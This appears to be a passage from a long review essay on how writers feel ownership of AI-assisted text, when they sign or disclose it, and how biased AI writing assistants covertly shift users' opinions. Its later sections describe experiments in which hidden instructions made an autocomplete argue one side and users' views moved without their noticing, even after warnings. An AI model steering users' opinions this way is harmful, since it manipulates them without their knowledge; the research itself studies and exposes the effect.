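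Fewer people said they definitely could have done the task without AI when they felt ownership of it (42%) than when they didn't (63%). Two respondents had wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but couldn't illustrate them, and were proud of the results when AI did the drawing. Another compared using AI to directing a human paralegal. Many of the tasks people didn't feel ownership of were ones they could do themselves but didn't want to, such as routine emails and formatting.

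That last point complicates the survey's main finding. One respondent described the disowned task as something they would "rather not have had to do in the first place". Someone who doesn't care about an email may both give it to an AI and feel no ownership of it, and might have felt little more after writing it themselves. Only an experiment that assigns people to lead or approve, as Yin's roughly did, can rule out this explanation.

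Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that they recruited through LinkedIn, Instagram, university mailing lists and their own professional networks, and that their respondents were mostly white, well educated and heavy users of AI. Many of the tasks didn't involve writing. The survey is useful for learning what can make people disown work, but not for estimating how often they do.

*From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* (Li, Xian and Du, 2026) reports similar comments from 50 students at five Chinese universities who had used various generative AI tools. One said of an assignment whose structure and wording came from AI, "I only accepted and modified it." Another had handed in an essay that the teacher praised as well structured. When a friend asked what its main argument was, the student answered, "I do not know, it's in there somewhere."

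Students who kept a sense of ownership often used AI as much as those who lost it. A philosophy student wrote an argument, then told the AI to oppose it. Another student made an outline, asked the AI for three counterarguments, rejected one that didn't fit the evidence, and rewrote the other two. A postgraduate who used AI for almost every assignment always started with his own plan, overruled the AI when he disagreed, and could explain every line of the result.

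Li and colleagues explain these accounts with Pierce's theory. Students who let the AI plan and write had little control over the reasoning, knew little of the content and put little of themselves into the work. The accounts may fit the theory too well, because the researchers began with both the theory and the distinction between "dependent outsourcing" and "reflective collaboration". When they disagreed about how to classify an account, they looked at evidence such as whether the student could later explain the work, so it is partly true by definition that reflective students could explain what they had written. The researchers did look for exceptions, and the heavy user who kept a sense of ownership was one of the cases that led them to conclude that frequency of use isn't what matters.

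In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues tested more directly how closely people know their own text by asking them to quote from an essay they had just written.

### Effort, words or decisions

Writers may feel less ownership of AI-assisted text because they put less effort into it, and people often value what they have worked for. In Joshi and Vogel's first experiment, people who reported more effort also reported more ownership (a correlation of 0.66). But effort, prompt length and similarity to the finished story all rose together from one condition to the next, so each would correlate with ownership even if only one of them mattered.

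People felt 1.7 points less ownership of a story when they gave the AI a 150-word prompt than when they wrote the story alone, although the two tasks didn't differ significantly in effort or mental demand. Dhillon and colleagues saw the same pattern with AI suggestions. Effort may contribute to the feeling of ownership, but it can't account for the whole loss.

The number of words people type doesn't explain their sense of ownership either. It correlated with ownership at 0.72 in Joshi and Vogel's first experiment, but in the second, people typed dozens of extra words and felt no more ownership. Joshi and Vogel then looked for ways to get people to write more without forcing them. In a third experiment, also published in 2024, people with short prompts had to hold down the submit button for up to 20 seconds. Average prompt length roughly doubled, from 35 words to 77. Some people kept writing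 short prompts and held the button, and one said this took far less effort than writing.

That experiment focused on length and didn't ask people to rate their ownership of each story. Joshi and Vogel's follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, found that ownership rose with prompt length. When they then added AI-generated suggestions for expanding the prompt, prompts became longer still, but ownership didn't increase. Apparently, extra words increase ownership only if they contain the writer's own ideas.

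Control over what the text says is a more likely explanation. Joshi and Vogel describe a 2022 experiment by Florian Lehmann and colleagues, who had people write on phones with a language model. People felt more ownership when they accepted suggestions by hand than when the software inserted text automatically. The two designs also affected how much people wrote and which words they used, so control wasn't the only difference. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), writers who used a modified version of CoAuthor, a research tool for writing with AI, attributed their strong sense of ownership to being in control, since they could write their own text and didn't feel nudged.

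The power to accept or refuse probably isn't enough by itself to make a writer feel that a text is their own. Wei's "in the loop" respondent and the student who only accepted and modified both had that power, but neither had a say in what the work would be. The illustrators, by contrast, drew nothing but decided what they wanted to see. If this is right, a writer who chooses the argument and lets AI phrase it should feel more ownership than one who polishes the phrasing of an argument the AI chose, even if the second writer types more of the final words. A simple experiment could test this.

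Voice has an independent effect on ownership, at least in writing. One of Wei's respondents disowned an email because "it sounded nothing like me". In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI help lowered ownership by about one point, and matching the AI to the writer's style restored roughly half of that. *The convergence paradox*, a theoretical article, argues that knowing other people get similar text from similar tools weakens ownership further, because the work no longer feels distinctive. But some people also disown work such as code, where voice isn't a factor. A respondent who didn't understand much of an AI-written codebase said, "I wouldn't consider this my work at all."

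Perhaps people rate a text lower simply because they know an AI was involved. Brookings, an American think tank, describes an experiment in which people judged identical slogans, some labelled as AI-made. The label made the task seem slightly less meaningful and had a sizeable effect on how much effort people wanted to contribute. The participants only judged the slogans, so the experiment doesn't measure whether people feel their own writing is theirs.

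Knowing that an AI helped can't explain why ownership rose from 1.80 to 4.57 as prompts got longer, because people knew about the AI at every prompt length. The collaborators in Yin's study knew too, and they reported about as much ownership as people who wrote by hand. Knowing could still account for some of the 1.5 to 1.7 points of ownership that were missing even with the longest prompts. To find out, researchers could send the same prompts to a human ghostwriter and to a model, and see whether people feel less ownership of the model's story. They could also tell some people that an AI had lightly revised their text when it hadn't.

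The evidence best fits the idea that people feel a text is theirs when they can recognise their own decisions in it. In Joshi and Vogel's first experiment, ownership correlated more strongly with the similarity between what people typed and the finished story (0.75) than with anything else measured, though this correlation was weaker in the second experiment. This idea also combines control with investment, which the experiments have not yet separated. It is less clear how much knowing a text closely matters by itself, because none of these experiments gave people a text they had studied closely but hadn't shaped.

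### Is the feeling a mistake?

People who feel less ownership may be right that they contributed less. Someone who types three nouns and gets back a story has little claim to it, so an average ownership score of 1.80 seems about right. Some writers reason carefully about their share. Seven writers in *From Use to Oversight* put their contribution at roughly 75% to 85%. One explained that the experiences were their own but CoAuthor had formulated most of the words.

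That writer's estimate is sensible, but nobody can check it because it depends on what is counted. The writer contributed less than half of the wording but nearly all of the content. Writers in the same study variously defined ownership as having their own ideas in the text, doing the writing themselves, or sounding genuine. The same essay can meet one of these definitions and fail another, and each person giving an ownership score has to decide which one to apply.

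People can also feel more ownership than they should. The social media writers, for instance, mostly didn't notice that the assistant was steering them. The student who couldn't state the essay's main argument told Li and colleagues that the friend's question prompted the realisation that "I had not actually written it". Until then, the student had apparently felt like its author, so in that case the loss of ownership corrected a mistake.

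It is harder to demonstrate that writers feel too little ownership. The slogan experiment suggests that a label alone can make people value work less, so a writer who did most of the thinking might feel too little ownership just because an AI was involved. Joshi and Vogel's participants who wrote a 150-word plot might have felt this way, but they had good reason to regard the result as less than fully theirs, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewritten their sentences without giving them a chance to object.

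In Pierce's theory, people can feel that something is theirs even if they didn't make it. A gardener feels that a garden is his because he has tended it, whoever laid it out. Pierce and colleagues also mention young children who insisted that a nursery rhyme was theirs because they had heard it first. They also thought that a strong sense of ownership could cause problems, such as a manager refusing to share ideas or decisions. A writer who is less attached to a draft may find it easier to cut a bad paragraph or accept a colleague's criticism.

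Weak ownership becomes a problem when the writer also feels less responsible for the text. The respondent who disowned the codebase didn't feel responsible for it either, and expected to be annoyed if it ever needed fixing. The respondent may be right about who wrote the code, but somebody would still have to fix it. Similarly, the housing officer may be right that a suggested paragraph isn't really hers, but if she therefore checks it less, a wrong date can still reach the tenant. None of these researchers planted errors in the texts, so their studies can't show whether people who feel less ownership also check less.

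## Why do people put their names to texts that do not feel like theirs?

People often sign AI-written texts that they think belong to the AI. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) named this habit after ghostwriters, who write speeches and memoirs for others without credit. Unlike most studies of AI writing, theirs measured psychological ownership separately from declared authorship, which is what a person tells others about who wrote a text.

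### A postcard from New York

In July 2022, thirty native English speakers each posted four postcards to a friend, as if they were visiting New York, on a website that looked like a blog. They wrote one postcard themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one GPT-3 postcard, chose another from three versions, and could not choose or change the last.

Participants then answered "To whom should this text belong?" on a slider that ran from "me" to "AI". Their answers were much closer to "AI" for all three of the AI's postcards than for the one they had written. Being allowed to edit made people feel more in control but didn't significantly raise their sense of ownership, possibly because 30 words is a small allowance and 30 people is a small sample. Across all the postcards, though, people who felt more in control also felt more ownership.

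The upload form had an empty box for the author's name, and only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI on each AI-written postcard. They gave credit roughly in proportion to what the AI had done. Everyone who credited it on the edited postcard also listed themselves or an unnamed human, while six of the seven who credited it on the unaltered postcard named the AI alone.

Making the text more personal didn't close the gap. Draxler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 for half of the participants on their own writing, including answers to 18 questions and five old texts such as emails. The other half got the ordinary model but believed it was personalised. The personalised postcards were somewhat closer to people's own writing, yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in ownership or in how they signed. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest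 benefit, and *Who Owns the Text?* found that matching a writer's style restored some ownership.

The postcard task makes the gap between signing a text and feeling ownership of it less damning. A name on a postcard normally identifies the sender, even if someone else chose the words. Participants also used the slider to rate who *should* own the text, which isn't quite the same as whose it feels like. And none of them had been to New York or had a friend waiting for the card, so signing it was partly role-play.

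### A ghostwriter called Sasha

In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues tested whether people treat an AI ghostwriter differently from a human one. Another 96 people each received two postcards. They believed that an AI had written one and a person called Sasha the other, both working from samples of the participant's writing. In fact, GPT-3 had written both without the samples. This time participants chose the author or authors from a list that included their own name, "AI", "GPT-3", "Human" and "Sasha".

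Seventy-one people (74%) credited the AI and 79 (82%) credited the supposed human. Draxler and colleagues call this difference highly significant, but they report a test statistic of 31.9, and the test they name can't give a value above 8 for these totals. The p-value could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.22, depending on how many people credited only one of the two. So the evidence that people withhold credit from an AI more readily than from a person is weak.

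People also felt slightly more ownership of the postcard when they thought an AI had written it (a difference of 0.21 standard deviations). Draxler and colleagues take this as a sign that people see AI as a tool rather than a co-author, and many participants said so. One wrote that it was "just like we don't mark that we used Word or Google Docs". Others thought that reviewing the text was enough, pointed out that human ghostwriters have long worked this way, or feared that friends would be offended by a card the sender hadn't bothered to write. Those who wanted AI credited mostly appealed to honesty, and one said that hiding it "feels a bit like cheating". One participant gave a further reason for crediting Sasha, which was that "we don't want to hurt their feelings".

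The share of people who credited the AI differed most between the two experiments. It was at most 23% when they had an empty box to fill in, and 74% when "AI" was on a list. Draxler and colleagues think the list reminded people that they could credit the AI. But in the second experiment, everyone also used the text as generated, the comparison with Sasha drew attention to credit, and ChatGPT had just come out. Still, many people who leave AI out are probably not determined to hide it.

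Feelings of ownership only weakly predicted who got credit. The correlation was 0.24 for crediting the AI and 0.26 for crediting Sasha, so ownership accounted for about 6% of the variation. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar finding by Wasi and colleagues, whose participants were willing to claim authorship of content they didn't feel they owned.

### What the signature claims

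*Owning what one did not make* (Hong, Li and colleagues, October 2026) approaches this question by separating ownership, agency and responsibility, which usually go together when people write for themselves. The paper reports no new data. Agency is the experience of having caused something through one's own actions. Responsibility is having to explain the work and answer for its effects. A person may not feel this responsibility even when others rightly expect them to take it.

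For example, the manager of a delivery depot has to send head office a report on last quarter's complaints. She gives an AI the figures, tells it to begin with late parcels, reads the draft once and signs it. She doesn't feel the report is hers. Her sense of agency is mixed, because she decided what came first but had no part in the AI's explanation for the delays. She is still fully responsible for the report because she could have held it back, so if it shows complaints falling when they rose, head office will ask her why.

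If she spends two days rewriting the draft, she gains ownership and agency, but she is no more responsible for sending it than before. If her assistant rewrites it instead, he may feel that the report is his, and he answers to her for his changes, but she still answers to head office. Ownership, agency and responsibility can therefore vary separately, and responsibility for sending the report stays with the person who can approve it.

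The separation is harder to apply if she signs without reading. Hong and colleagues expect people to judge whether someone is answerable by what that person knew and had the authority to approve. This manager had the authority but did not know what she was approving, and if ignorance reduced her responsibility, complacency would become an excuse. It makes more sense to hold her responsible for what she would have learned from a reasonable check. Hong and colleagues come close to this standard when they tie blame to foreseeable harm and avoidable decisions.

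They also argue that whether a signature is justified depends on the role it implies. "Approved by" describes the manager's role accurately, while "written by" overstates it. They call this mismatch between signature and role an *authorship legitimation deficit*, and say that a low sense of ownership alone doesn't create one. The name on a postcard could mean "sent by" or "written by", so Draxler's participants may have signed honestly in the first sense but misleadingly in the second.

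Hong and colleagues predict that people who understand such a mismatch will decline or qualify the title if they have little to lose by doing so, and will keep quiet if their income depends on it. The postcard experiments loosely fit the first part of this prediction, since far more people shared the credit when the form made it easy.

### What it costs to admit AI help

People have some reason to expect that disclosing AI help will count against them. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), readers attributed less ownership to writers when they knew the writers had used AI for editing. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people learn less about a sender's moral character from a message labelled as AI-assisted. One of the test messages was an apology to a colleague after a badly received event.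 An apology is meant to show that the sender cares, so labelling it as AI-assisted defeats much of its purpose.

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, showed 727 people descriptions of AI-assisted writing and found that readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. People considered disclosure more necessary when the AI had made an irreplaceable contribution, when its words went directly into the text, and when the writer hadn't deliberately steered it. The effort that went into the writing made no significant difference, so a writer's hard work may not change whether readers expect disclosure.

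A plain "written with AI" label covers both someone who had AI fix the commas and someone who pasted in the whole text. This may be why, in the survey by Wei and colleagues, willingness to disclose had little to do with pride. Some people in the survey feared that a label would erase their own contribution. Draxler and colleagues suggest adapting the lists that scientific journals use to record who did what, such as drafting a paper or supervising the work. The depot manager could then write "drafted by AI from our complaints data, checked and approved by me". Head office would learn much more from this than from the label, provided that she had really checked the draft.

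### Goals that people did not write

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak ownership affects what people do later, as well as feelings and credit. In early 2026 they asked 470 American adults who had made no New Year's resolutions to write at least 100 words about the past year. Half then wrote three personal goals of 30 to 50 words each. The other half received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and had to retype them word for word so that both groups did some typing.

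GPT-5.2 wrote better goals by the usual checklist, which asks whether a goal is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored its goals at 4.69 out of 5 and people's own at 3.70, and human raters agreed on a sample of 90. But the people who received those goals felt less ownership of them and were less committed to them:

| | Own goals | GPT-5.2's goals |
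|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Goals acted on after two weeks (of 3) | 1.95 | 1.43 |
| People who acted on at least two goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The last two rows show what the 332 people who returned for the follow-up said they had done. People also remembered GPT-5.2's goals less accurately, despite having typed them out.

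A gap of 26 percentage points is large, and random assignment makes it very likely that receiving AI-written goals caused it. It is much less certain that lost ownership was the reason. Chi and colleagues estimate that ownership accounts for 32% of the effect on action, but their confidence interval only just excludes zero. They measured ownership before anyone could act, so acting on a goal cannot have produced the feeling of owning it.

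Some goals may have suited people better than others. GPT-5.2 both chose and worded its goals, using a short account of the person's past year that deliberately avoided mentioning goals. Someone who writes about a hard year at work might get a goal about networking when she really wants to learn to swim. She would feel little ownership of that goal and do little about it because it was a poor choice for her. People writing their own goals could also pick something they were about to do anyway. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers could let everyone choose their own goals and have GPT-5.2 word them for half the participants.

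Most texts aren't much like personal goals. Chi and colleagues note that an email is finished once someone sends it, whereas a goal has no value until the person acts on it. A complaint letter can win a refund even if its sender has forgotten every word. The results probably apply best to texts that commit the writer to something, such as a study plan, a lesson plan or a letter promising a tenant that the boiler will work by Friday. If the housing officer let an AI word that promise and remembers it as poorly as people remembered the goals GPT-5.2 wrote, the boiler may not be fixed in time.

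### Do people check less, or accept less blame?

*Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025) argues that people who feel that a text is the AI's will feel less control over it and so watch less closely for errors. This is an inference, and no experiment described here has tested it by changing how much ownership people feel and then counting the errors they miss.

One experiment suggests that how well people check AI suggestions can change while their sense of ownership stays the same. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with suggestions from GPT-3.5, and the researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. Half had watched a video on how to use the tool, and the other half had watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. Those who watched the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their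 letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. Both groups reported a similarly high sense of ownership.

That difference between the groups may not be reliable, because a pilot with eight people found the opposite. The comparison also can't show whether, within each group, the writers who felt less ownership let more errors through. But it does show that writers who feel strong ownership of a text don't always check it carefully.

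Checking a text carefully could also increase the writer's sense of ownership, rather than result from it. In interviews by Li and colleagues, the students who kept a sense of ownership were the ones who evaluated and revised what the AI gave them. Checking helps a person know the text better and often leads to changes, and both should increase ownership. So a survey that found careful checkers felt more ownership would not show that ownership had made them careful.

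The evidence on blame is mixed and comes from imagined cases. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. As AI's part grew from small to large, ownership ratings fell from 5.66 to 3.88 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87. But the scenarios also gave the human less authority as the AI did more, and it is reasonable to hold people less responsible for what they don't control. Both ratings could therefore have fallen without either affecting the other.

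Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people can accept more blame when their partner is an AI. Participants imagined that their two-member team at a bank had made a harmful mistake, such as unfairly rejecting loan applicants, with no indication of which member was at fault. They rated their own responsibility 7 to 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to people's belief that an AI is less free to act otherwise.

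These results are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. A person may feel less responsible as an AI takes over more of a decision, and still feel more responsible than if a human colleague had done the same part. Neither study involved writing, and it is easier to accept blame for an imaginary loan than for a real report that could end a career.

### The case for signing

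Signing an AI-written text has many precedents. Politicians deliver speeches that others wrote, managers sign letters that secretaries drafted, and authors publish books under their own names after editors have rewritten whole chapters. Hong and colleagues add the example of a photographer whom the US Supreme Court treated as an author in 1884 because he had conceived and arranged the picture, even though a machine had recorded it. If authorship required producing every detail by hand, many respected authors would not qualify.

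Signing also gives readers a person to hold to account. A tenant who gets a letter with a wrong date needs to know whom to call, and naming GPT-3 as the author would not tell her. According to Draxler and colleagues, OpenAI required people who published GPT-3's text to put their own or their company's name to it and to state that AI had generated it. Under those rules, taking responsibility for a text and disclosing who worded it are separate duties that one person can fulfil.

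The ghostwriting precedent is weaker as a defence of not disclosing an AI's help. Ghostwriters agree to go without credit and are usually paid, but this mostly settles what the signer owes the ghostwriter. An AI has no claim to credit if it is only a tool, as many participants thought. What the signer owes the reader depends on what the reader takes the name to mean. Few people are misled when a minister reads out a speechwriter's sentences, but a teacher marking an essay or a widow reading a letter of condolence relies on the name to show whose thoughts these are.

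Some fields have never accepted ghostwriting on these terms. Medical journals have had trouble with papers that uncredited writers produced for others to sign, so the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors require more of an author than taking responsibility for the paper. An author must also contribute substantially to the research, draft or critically revise the text, and approve the final version.

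In everyday work, there is a strong case for letting people sign text that doesn't feel like theirs, as long as they have done what the signature implies. The depot manager doesn't need to have written her report or feel that it is hers, but she does need to have checked its claims against the complaints data. The lawyers who filed briefs citing invented cases were fully responsible for those briefs, but that responsibility didn't ensure that the cases were real.

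## How do complacency and lost ownership differ from informational influence?

The depot manager who signed an AI's report on complaints had no part in its explanation for the late parcels. Suppose the draft blames two vans that kept breaking down, and she believes it after checking the repair log. The draft has changed her mind through informational influence, even though she wasn't complacent and may still feel that the report isn't hers. AI suggestions can change people's minds without their noticing, and researchers don't yet know exactly how.

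### Three ways to change a writer's mind

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) discusses three possible routes. *Informational influence* is a change of view caused by facts or arguments a person has taken in, as when the manager learns about the vans. *Normative influence* is a change of view or behaviour caused by the wish to meet others' expectations. The manager might settle on the vans because she thinks head office expects managers to report faulty equipment and not to complain about staffing.

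*Behavioural influence* is a change of view that follows from doing something at another's prompting, such as writing down an argument. If the manager had no opinion about the delays but accepted several suggested sentences about the vans, she might conclude from her own report that she blames the vans. The first two ideas come from research on how people influence each other. Jakesch and colleagues added the third by extending research on *nudges*, which change what people do by making one option easier than the others.

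Informational influence is easiest to see in a conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that argued against it. In the first of two experiments, which used GPT-4, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. When people were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points. This was not detectably different from 10.9, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about six points.

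In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation, so most of the persuasion evidently came from the content.

### What closer attention can do

Informational influence requires the writer to take in the suggested content, whereas complacency means accepting it without examining it. If the manager accepts the paragraph about the vans without reading it, she may send head office a false explanation, but she can't come to believe an explanation she hasn't read. Reading more carefully should therefore make complacency less likely, but it won't necessarily protect her from persuasion and could even expose her to more of it.

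Careful thinkers may be easier to persuade with facts. In an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories with GPT-4 Turbo, Costello and colleagues found that beliefs changed more among people who described themselves as willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. A score one standard deviation higher on this trait was associated with about 3.7 more points of belief change. They measured the trait about 12 days after the conversation, so people may have called themselves open-minded because they had changed their minds.

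Fact-checking helps when the suggestion is false. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from a 2026 experiment. After a person typed "In my view", the AI suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A writer who looked this up would learn that the US Supreme Court upheld the death penalty in 1976, and might drop the claim. But if the AI had instead suggested that courts sometimes sentence innocent people to death, checking would have confirmed that claim.

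True statements can mislead if they all come from one side. Suppose a writer is undecided about the death penalty, and each good argument against it multiplies the odds that she thinks it wrong by 1.5. After three arguments the odds are

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 to 1

which is a probability of about 77%. She could verify all three and still end up there. Her mistake would be to treat them as a fair sample. If she knew that the assistant only ever produced arguments on that side, she could infer nothing from the absence of arguments on the other.

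Arguing with an AI's suggestions might protect a writer better than reading them closely. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, and many thought its opinions were fixed or not really opinions, which left little reason to argue.

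Writers have even less reason to argue with an inline suggestion, because it disappears when they type and they get no reply. Most reactive writers asked only "Do I agree?", which leaves a reasonable but one-sided argument unchallenged.

The same writer can also be persuaded and become complacent within a few minutes. The writer who stopped reading suggestions after the fourth sentence also told Bhat and colleagues that a suggestion had "kinda convinced me that the cons are more". The sentences this writer read in full were probably persuasive, and agreeing with them made it seem safe to accept the rest unread. Being persuaded may therefore be one way people become complacent.

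### An assistant with an opinion

Bhat and colleagues analysed logs from an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues tested whether a biased writing assistant changes what people think. Jakesch's team recruited 1,506 Americans online and asked each to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. Of the participants, 507 wrote alone, 508 had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that criticised it.

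Both assistants ran on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. About 1.5 seconds after the writer paused, a suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear letter by letter. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key or ask for another.

The researchers steered GPT-3 by inserting an invisible instruction before the person's text. When people argued strongly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions tended to take that side too, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the latest sentence. After that, 86% of the complete sentences it suggested took the intended side.

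A separate group of 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts. People writing alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Jakesch and colleagues report that, compared with people writing alone, those whose assistant favoured social media were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant criticised it were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad.

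These figures must be ratios of odds rather than probabilities, because doubling 38% would give 76%, too large to fit the average change in the posts. Doubling the odds would raise the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44% and of critical ones from 38% to about 55%, which is still a large effect for an assistant that people could ignore.

People's own opinions changed less than their posts. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect size (d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, both usually considered small.

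Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Among those whose opinion its suggestions supported, 10% said the suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose opinion they contradicted. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

### Were people just in a hurry?

Paid participants might accept any suggestion to finish sooner, so Jakesch and colleagues compared fast and slow writers. They scored each sentence as −1 if it criticised social media, 1 if it praised it, and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores. Overall, an assistant moved posts 0.29 towards the view it promoted. The shift was 0.38 among people who took less than 160 seconds, and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. The fast writers' shift is about the same as turning one critical sentence in a five-sentence post into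 a favourable one, which changes the average by 0.4.

Complacency probably explains part of the difference, since people in a hurry are likely to check suggestions less. But accepting text also saves time, so someone who read every suggestion, agreed with most and accepted them would finish early too, and their post would lean just as far. The comparison covers only the opinions in the posts, so it can't show whether fast writers changed their minds more.

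Haste isn't the whole explanation, because four to six minutes is enough time to write five sentences. People with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from GPT-3. About a quarter of these people accepted no suggestions.

### The argument from the first sentence

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that information alone changed people's views. They reason that if the assistant's arguments had convinced people, opinions should have shifted gradually as the arguments accumulated. Instead, the posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence, and by a similar amount throughout.

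This argument is weak because the first suggestion could have persuaded writers before they finished their first sentence. Someone who typed "I think social media" and paused would see a suggestion about 1.5 seconds later, and could read two sentences of argument before typing another word.

The arguments were also familiar. Most adults already know that social media helps relatives keep in touch and that children use it to bully each other. One reminder of such a fact can have its effect at once, and a fourth may add very little. A writer who accepts a suggested ending to a sentence also changes the opinion in the post immediately, whatever he believes, so the pattern in the posts is weak evidence of when his beliefs changed. The researchers asked for opinions only after people had finished writing. To test for a gradual change, they would have to ask at several points, or hold back all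 suggestions until people had completed a sentence or two.

They also take people's lack of awareness as a sign that the influence was partly subconscious. That may be true, but a person can understand and remember an argument without noticing that the other arguments all supported the same side.

Their evidence for behavioural influence has a similar gap. The assistant strongly influenced people who accepted many suggestions, as one would expect if writing an argument down makes people believe it. But people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its text. The researchers can't fully separate the two explanations because they asked about people's prior views only at the end, when the assistant had already influenced the answers somewhat.

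In discussing normative influence, Jakesch and colleagues point out that most participants considered the assistant knowledgeable. Even among those it contradicted, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise. This is better evidence of informational influence, because believing that an adviser knows the subject is a reason to accept its information. Normative influence would require people to want the assistant's approval or fear seeming unreasonable, and participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

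### Autocomplete against a list

Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues, including Jakesch and Bhat, later tested the informational explanation more directly in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Their study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others could press the tab key to accept suggestions from GPT-3.5, which were about 24 words long and favoured testing. Another group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without an assistant. Everyone then answered a survey with the question about testing hidden among questions on other topics.

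People who had the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position afterward, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who had written alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their views shifted too. The half point is an average over everyone who had the assistant, so it doesn't measure the shift in this smaller group.

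The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote, which the 2023 study had not done. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. The opinions of people who wrote with it moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote alone didn't move.

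Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, "We told people before, and after, to be careful, and nothing helped."

The suggestions had more effect than the same arguments in a list, so the researchers conclude that the influence comes partly from people working the AI's viewpoints into their own writing. That inference is reasonable, but the list differed from the suggestions in other ways. People read the list once, before they started writing, and could skim it. The suggestions appeared repeatedly, when the writer had stopped to think, and continued what she had just typed. They may simply have conveyed the information more effectively.

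Experiments without co-writing support this alternative. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, on nearly 77,000 people. Conversations with an AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message. An interactive format can therefore be more persuasive than a static one without the person adopting the AI's words.

The results fit each explanation only partly:

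| Explanation | What it predicts | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Informational influence | Reading the arguments is enough, so people who accept nothing should shift, and a list should work about as well as autocomplete | People who accepted nothing did shift, but the list had a weaker effect |
| Normative influence | People go along with an assistant to meet expectations, and should do so less after a warning | Writers showed little sign of feeling obliged, and warnings didn't help |
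| Behavioural influence | Autocomplete should work better than a list, and people who write more of the AI's side should shift more | Autocomplete did work better; frequent accepters shifted strongly, but often agreed already |
| Complacency | Hurried writers' texts should lean further, and people who accept nothing should be unaffected | Hurried writers' posts leaned further (0.38 against 0.20), but people who accepted nothing still changed their opinions |

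The failure of the warnings is hard to interpret. A writer who has just learned that capital trials sometimes convict innocent people has no reason to disregard that fact when told that the assistant is biased. She should remember that there are opposing arguments, but a warning doesn't supply them. Complacency would give a clearer prediction, because a warned writer should check more and accept fewer bad sentences. Even then, her opinion might not change back, because the arguments that passed her checks would still support the same side.

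*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation with an AI gives some protection against political persuasion. In a conversation, a person knows that the AI is arguing with her and can answer. A writer concentrating on her next sentence may forget the warning by the time a suggestion appears. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might have to appear alongside the suggestions to work.

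### Changing one's mind without pressing tab

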